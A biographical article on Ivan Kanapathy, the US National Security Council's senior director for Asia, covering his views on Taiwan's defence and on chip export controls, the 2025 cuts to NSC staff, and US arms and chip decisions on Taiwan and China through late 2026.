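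Of Kanapathy's two chapters for Pottinger's 2024 book, "The Boiling Moat", one was on countering China's use of force and the other on countering its gray-zone activities, or pressure short of open war. He discussed both subjects on Taiwanese television that July (Chen, 2024, *China may opt for invasion over blockade, says advisor*).

Asked how China might attack Taiwan, Kanapathy thought an invasion with very large forces was more likely than a blockade, because he had found the Taiwanese resilient and unlikely to give up without a fight. A blockade succeeds only if the population gives in, and if Xi expects the Taiwanese to hold out, it would mostly give the United States and Japan time to respond.

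Other analysts think Xi would much rather avoid an invasion. According to a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2023), he would have to choose at the start of one between striking American bases, which would greatly widen the war, and leaving them alone, which would risk a devastating response from them. That choice makes coercion and isolation more attractive. Freymann (2026), in *The Real Threat to Taiwan*, imagines a crisis that begins with Chinese coast guard ships making "routine customs inspections" of merchant vessels bound for Taiwan.

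Kanapathy's reasoning does not fully address this scenario. Taiwan's people may well refuse to surrender, but Beijing could begin by asking for much less, such as control over which ships dock. These inspections would also exploit the kind of gap he had warned about in 2022, because it is unclear whether a customs check counts as an attack.

Kanapathy described Chinese bomber flights around Taiwan as a political message that the Taiwanese had to handle correctly, not as a military threat. This fits Taiwan's decision in 2021 to stop sending up fighters against every intruder, a practice that was wearing out its pilots and aircraft. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, took a darker view in February 2025, calling China's maneuvers around Taiwan rehearsals. If Paparo is right, the flights have military value even when nobody fires, because Chinese crews gain practice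 and Taiwan gets used to seeing them close by.

### Export controls, chips and AI

Kanapathy's main article on economic policy, "America Is Showering China With New Restrictions", appeared in Foreign Policy in February 2022. Sayers and Kanapathy (2022) described a series of new measures as "fundamentally transforming" economic relations. Eric Sayers was a managing director at Beacon by 2025, and firms like it help clients understand such restrictions. The description fits advanced technology better than trade as a whole. Oertel reminded the commission that trade between the United States and China had grown in 2022, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) also distinguishes the technology controls from the broader trade that continued.

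He was blunter about how well the controls worked. In October 2022 he told the New York Times that firms could evade the Entity List fairly easily because each listing covered a particular name and address. In February 2023, speaking to the same newspaper about Chinese support for Russia, he again called evasion "quite easy", through front companies or new names and addresses. A simple case would work like this:

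1. Commerce lists Company A at an address in Shenzhen, so an American distributor needs a license to sell it controlled chips.
2. A's owners have a friend register Company B in Hong Kong, with a different director and address.
3. B orders the chips. The distributor checks B against the list, finds no match and ships them.
4. B resells them to A. This breaks American law, but B has no property in the United States and can close within weeks.

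Once investigators find B, Commerce can list it too, and the owners can set up Company C.

Companies can also get around a listing without breaking the law. Commerce listed Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, in June 2019. Former Sugon executives then started a server company called Nettrix, which worked with Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft, as the New York Times reported in 2024. Commerce did not list Nettrix until March 2025.

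Controls on a product avoid part of this problem. The October 2022 rules required a license to sell the most advanced AI chips to any buyer in China, so a buyer could no longer get around the controls by using a new name inside the country, though it might still do so through a front company in a third country.

In his testimony, Kanapathy urged Washington not to hesitate to use "unilateral and extraterritorial economic tools", which bind foreign companies as well as American ones. He conceded that American companies had good reason to worry about losing sales to European rivals. This had been the main objection of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), which called the October 2022 controls a risky gamble because no other country had joined them and foreign suppliers might "backfill", or replace, whatever American firms could no longer sell. By June 2023, Japan had matched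 the controls on chipmaking equipment and the Netherlands was about to. This supports Kanapathy's view that allies follow when Washington goes first, although persuading them took months of negotiation. He noted that Germany, whose optics firms make parts that no one else can, had not followed.

His sharpest criticism was of licensing. He wrote that officials were granting licenses to certain American companies while blocking their foreign competitors, which in effect gave the favored firms a monopoly on selling sensitive technology to China and damaged American credibility with allies. He named no companies, but he cited a Reuters report on sales to Huawei and may have had those sales in mind. If so, the criticism also applies to the first Trump administration, which licensed Intel and Qualcomm to sell chips to Huawei in late 2020, while he was on the NSC staff.

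He also supported plans by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, to build a factory in Germany. Many people in Taiwan feared that factories abroad would weaken other countries' reasons to protect the island. Kanapathy dismissed the claim that such factories would "hollow out" Taiwan's industry as Chinese propaganda, and argued that they could not run without a steady supply of people, materials and information from Taiwan. That is probably true of a new plant, but less true of one that has had years to train its own engineers and find local suppliers.

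Beyond this he said almost nothing in public about AI. He treated AI chips as a military and industrial matter and made no known statement about AI models or their safety. He also did not say how powerful a chip American companies should be allowed to sell to China, the question behind the export decisions of 2025 and 2026.

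## Senior director for Asia since January 2025

Kanapathy returned to the White House on January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's second inauguration, to run the office where he had once been a director. Public biographies still listed him as senior director for Asia in early 2026. There is no known announcement since then of his departure or a successor, so he probably still had the job in early December 2026. This is far from certain, though, because so many people left the NSC staff that year.

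### The job and its borders

Beacon Global Strategies announced the appointment the day Kanapathy started. It described his role as covering "East Asia security issues", which is narrower than his title, senior director for Asia. A separate office for South and Central Asia, under Ricky Gill, handled India. David Feith was senior director for technology, so chip exports to China were at least partly Feith's responsibility. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative, all outside the NSC, had the main responsibility for trade.

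On Kanapathy's second day, the White House sent home about 160 staff on loan from other agencies while it checked whether they supported Trump's agenda. The president seemed less focused on China than before. In *Trump 1.0 vs. Trump 2.0*, Davis suggested to Feith that China had been the main focus of security and trade policy in the first term but not in the second. Feith replied that the first administration had also dealt with ISIS, Syria and Iran, and that Trump's China tariffs had dominated policymaking then because they broke so sharply with the past.

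### Loomer's campaign

Laura Loomer is a far-right activist with a large online following and, at times, direct access to Trump. On April 2, 2025, she met him in the Oval Office and named NSC officials she considered disloyal. The national security adviser, Mike Waltz, was in a poor position to protect them, because nine days earlier The Atlantic had revealed that he had added its editor to a group chat about air strikes in Yemen. Within a day, Feith and several other NSC officials lost their jobs, as The Wire China reported. Trump said he sometimes listened to Loomer's recommendations but denied that she had caused the firings.

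Loomer also attacked Kanapathy that month, citing his links to Beacon. The firm's founders include Philippe Reines and Andrew Shapiro, who had worked for Hillary Clinton, and Jeremy Bash, a former CIA chief of staff. Bash was one of 51 former intelligence officials who signed a letter in October 2020 saying that the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop looked like a Russian operation. Trump revoked the signatories' security clearances on his first day back in office.

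The criticism of Kanapathy was guilt by association, since Beacon also employed Republicans and he had already served almost three years in Trump's first White House. The firm's undisclosed clients were a better reason for scrutiny than its founders' politics. Nobody has explained publicly why Kanapathy kept his job and Feith did not.

### Rubio takes over, and the Asia office loses its staff

Trump removed Waltz on May 1 and gave his duties to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, the first person since Henry Kissinger to hold both posts. Waltz's deputy, Alex Wong, an Asia specialist whom Loomer had also attacked, left as well. Two new deputies, Andy Baker and Robert Gabriel, replaced him.

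The largest cuts came on Friday, May 23, just before a holiday weekend. Late that afternoon the NSC put more than 100 people on leave by email and gave them about half an hour to clear their desks. The Financial Times reported that Kanapathy would stay but that the administration had fired his entire staff. Fired detailees went back to the departments that had lent them, so the government kept most of their expertise, but his office lost it.

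A senior director without directors can still brief the president, listen in on calls with foreign leaders and phone an assistant secretary. But he loses the staff who write options papers, record the decisions made in meetings and follow up with departments that miss their deadlines.

In a single week, Japan's prime minister might be due in Washington, North Korea might test a missile, and the Commerce Department might propose licensing a new chip for China. In a fully staffed office, a different director would handle each of these and the senior director would read their drafts. Working alone, he would probably leave the visit to the State Department and the missile to the Pentagon, and read Commerce's memo the night before the meeting. He could object to the memo, but he would have no competing paper to offer and no one to ask the intelligence agencies whether Commerce had its facts right.

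Rubio's two jobs partly make up for this, since State's East Asia bureau can draft papers for the White House. However, the Pentagon and Commerce may not accept a State Department paper as neutral.

It isn't clear how long Kanapathy worked alone. A June 2026 report in the Liberty Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, hints that the NSC had at least one person junior to him working on Taiwan by then. Cheng Li-wun, who chairs the Kuomintang, had expected to meet NSC officials at the White House on June 10. According to Chinascope's *KMT Chair Cheng Li-wun Unable to Meet U.S. National Security Council Officials* (2026), which summarizes the report, the NSC first moved the meeting to AIT's Washington headquarters, with a lower-level representative, and then canceled it. Some observers linked this to her criticism of American arms sales. The Liberty Times is unsympathetic to her party, and the summary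 does not name Kanapathy.

### Is a smaller NSC better?

The administration argued that the NSC staff had gone from coordinating the departments to rivaling them. Rubio said the cuts returned it to its original purpose. Robert O'Brien, the last national security adviser of Trump's first term, had already cut the policy staff by about a third while Kanapathy worked there. In May 2025, O'Brien and his former chief of staff, Alexander Gray, proposed cutting it to about 60, roughly the number under President Eisenhower. A small staff has fewer people who can leak or slow down a decision the president has already made. Some officials outside the White House had also wanted a weaker NSC. According to Reuters' *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (2026), people at State and the Pentagon privately complained about its dominance under Biden.

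Critics answered that someone still has to make the departments agree, or they will pursue separate policies and the president will hear from whoever reaches him last. They also warned that a staff chosen for loyalty would be slow to bring him bad news. Reuters found that most NSC staffers had been excluded from key decisions since Rubio took over.

The critics have the stronger case on Asia, because in 2026 senior officials publicly contradicted one another about both arms for Taiwan and chips for China. But a bigger staff might not have prevented that, since Trump often decides such matters himself. In his first term, he overruled a fully staffed NSC on the ZTE ban.

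### What carries his name

There are few public references to Kanapathy in the job. Apart from coverage of his appointment, Loomer's attacks and the May 2025 cuts, the main one is an undated biography from the 21st Century China Center, which gives his NSC title and then describes his earlier career.

The silence is fairly normal, because senior directors do much of their work in meetings the White House does not announce and usually brief reporters as "a senior administration official". The stories below quote several such officials. Any of them could be Kanapathy, or someone at State or the Treasury, so their words can't be attributed to him.

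The decisions that follow all fell at least partly within his field. No public account says what he advised on any of them.

### President Lai's New York stopover

In late July 2025, the Financial Times reported that the administration had refused to let Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, stop in New York on his way to Paraguay, Guatemala and Belize, after Beijing objected. Taiwanese presidents cannot make official visits to the United States, but since the 1990s they have often stopped there on longer trips. Tsai Ing-wen stopped in New York in 2019 and 2023, and Lai did so in 2023 as vice president.

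Neither government confirmed the report. Lai's office said he had no plans to travel soon, citing typhoon damage in southern Taiwan and tariff talks with Washington. The State Department called the question hypothetical because Taiwan had announced no trip. Both statements could be true even if Washington had refused the trip before it was announced. Bessent was meeting Chinese negotiators in Stockholm that week, which made a concession to Beijing plausible, but the evidence for the refusal still comes from anonymous sources.

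### Chips for China: the H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip, to stay under the export limits that the Biden administration set in October 2023. The Trump administration blocked its export anyway in April 2025 by requiring a license, then said in July that it would grant licenses. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from the licensed sales.

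In December Trump went much further, saying he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the United States. The government rates chips by "total processing performance", which combines the speed of a chip's calculations with their numerical precision. The 2023 export threshold was 4,800. The H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. In January 2026 Commerce changed its rules to allow case-by-case approval.

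David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, was the policy's main defender in the White House. (He is not the David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations who wrote with Kanapathy about deterrence.) He argued that Chinese companies that could buy American chips would stay dependent on them, while a ban would give Huawei a protected market and the money to catch up. Opponents replied that China's shortage of computing power was America's main advantage in AI, and that chips sold to private firms would also help the Chinese military.

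The opponents included people close to Kanapathy. Matt Pottinger, his old boss, and Feith signed a letter in July 2025 urging Commerce to block the H20 again. Kanapathy had never said in public where the limit on chips should be, so what he had written about export controls is not enough to conclude that he agreed with them.

The sales were also tied to trade. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the H20 decision was part of a deal on rare-earth magnets, of which China is the dominant producer. In November 2026, a senior official told reporters, "We do not negotiate American export controls" (quoted in Stanton 2026, *Trump Asia trip*). If Lutnick was right, the official's statement could be true only if the policy had changed since 2025.

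By then the administration was divided over enforcement. Stanton describes a public dispute between Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over restrictions on Megaspeed, a technology company based in Singapore. US intelligence had reportedly concluded that China's Ministry of State Security recruited a former Megaspeed executive to gather information about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and perhaps to influence Nvidia's position on chip sales. Trump said he was not convinced. No public evidence shows that the former executive changed Nvidia's decisions or American policy.

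Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, asked why Commerce had not blacklisted the company. The Atlantic Council's *Beyond the spy scandal* (2026) concluded instead that Washington needs to help companies protect their technology and sensitive information from foreign threats. The interagency process is meant to settle disputes like this one between two cabinet departments, but with Feith gone, it is not obvious who at the NSC would handle it.

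### Arms for Taiwan

On December 17, 2025, the administration announced about $11 billion in arms for Taiwan, the largest package ever. It included 82 HIMARS truck-mounted rocket launchers, 60 self-propelled howitzers, anti-tank missiles and Altius attack drones. Most of these weapons suit the asymmetric defense that Kanapathy had argued for, but the Pentagon had wanted the same thing for years, so the package's contents don't show whether he influenced it. China responded with sanctions on American arms companies and, at the end of the month, large live-fire exercises around the island.

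Taiwan received its first Altius drones from an earlier order in August 2025, and by February 2026 its army was denying reports that they had performed badly in tests, according to O'Connor, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Weekly Arms Update*.

Congress had cleared a second package, worth about $14 billion, in January 2026, and it needed only Trump's approval, according to Al Jazeera's *US pausing $14bn arms sale to Taiwan due to Iran war*. O'Connor and colleagues noted reports that the next sale could combine PAC-3 missile interceptors with radars and counter-drone systems. Trump said in February that he would decide "pretty soon", but he still had not done so when he went to Beijing in May. He later suggested that arms sales to Taiwan could be a "bargaining chip" with China.

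Within days, Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, gave a second explanation. He told a Senate subcommittee on May 21 that sales to Taiwan were on hold to make sure American forces had enough munitions for the war with Iran, and added that "we have plenty". The Washington Examiner's *Taiwan has not received notification of pause in US arms sales* (2026) reported that Taiwan had received no notice of any pause. A senior US official then told Reuters that long-term arms sales had nothing to do with the war, according to Semafor's *Taipei downplays US arms sales concerns*.

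Cao's account makes some sense for weapons that are ready to ship, because Taiwan and American forces would be drawing on the same stocks, but less for a new sale. Taiwan would wait years for missiles ordered in 2026, so approving the sale would not have taken any from the forces fighting Iran. Trump's own remark is the simpler explanation for that delay. The remark is also hard to reconcile with Reagan's assurance that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales, an assurance O'Brien's NSC helped publicize in 2020.

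The Beijing summit changed less than many in Taipei had feared. FPRI's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) notes that Trump did not move from "not supporting" Taiwan's independence to "opposing" it, as Xi apparently wanted, and did not publicly commit to curtailing arms sales. FPRI still thought US commitments had become ambiguous in an "unstrategic" way, because the uncertainty served no purpose.

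Chu and Julienne (2026) had been more hopeful in February. They argued that Trump was only one of several forces in Taiwan policy, and that Congress, American technology companies and the government agencies that work with Taiwan would act as counterweights. The $14 billion package shows the limits of those counterweights, since Congress did its part but the president held up the sale.

### The September summit in Washington

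Xi came to Washington in late September 2026. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng began talks to prepare the visit on September 20, four days before the leaders met, with possible agreements on trade and AI under consideration, according to CNA's *Top US, Chinese economic officials meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The Treasury was therefore the visible channel for the preparations, as it had been in Stockholm the year before. Many American executives attended the state dinner, while Xi brought his top economic officials but not China's business leaders, according to CNA's *What corporate China's absence from Trump-Xi state banquet says about US-China business* (2026).

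The two presidents were due to meet again in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Heads to the ASEAN and APEC Summits With Big Plans* (2026) expected little from the trip because governments in the region were wary and Trump's party had just lost control of Congress.

### The reshuffle of 2026 and his present status

Kanapathy's superiors changed again during these months. Gabriel left for the private sector in late May 2026, and Mike Needham, one of Rubio's closest aides at State, became a deputy national security adviser. In early June Reuters reported that Charles McLaughlin, the senior director for Europe and Russia, was about to leave, and two of its sources expected more departures within weeks. A White House official said McLaughlin was leaving because his loan from the National Defense University was expiring.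 Kanapathy, who came from a private firm, was not on such a loan.

In August, news came that Baker would leave too. *White House national security official to depart administration* (Slattery, 2026) describes him as low-key but influential, and as a skeptic of long foreign conflicts. With his departure, both deputies who took over in May 2025 had left or were leaving. Reuters thought the arrival of Rubio's allies might restore some of the NSC's influence. If so, Kanapathy's office could benefit, unless Rubio prefers to put one of his own people there.

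The White House named 17 officials who would travel with Trump to Asia on November 16, and Kanapathy was not among them. His absence is weak evidence that he had left, because the list included no regional specialist from the NSC. It also omitted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and, apart from cabinet members and a few senior advisers, consisted mostly of Trump's personal, communications and logistics aides.
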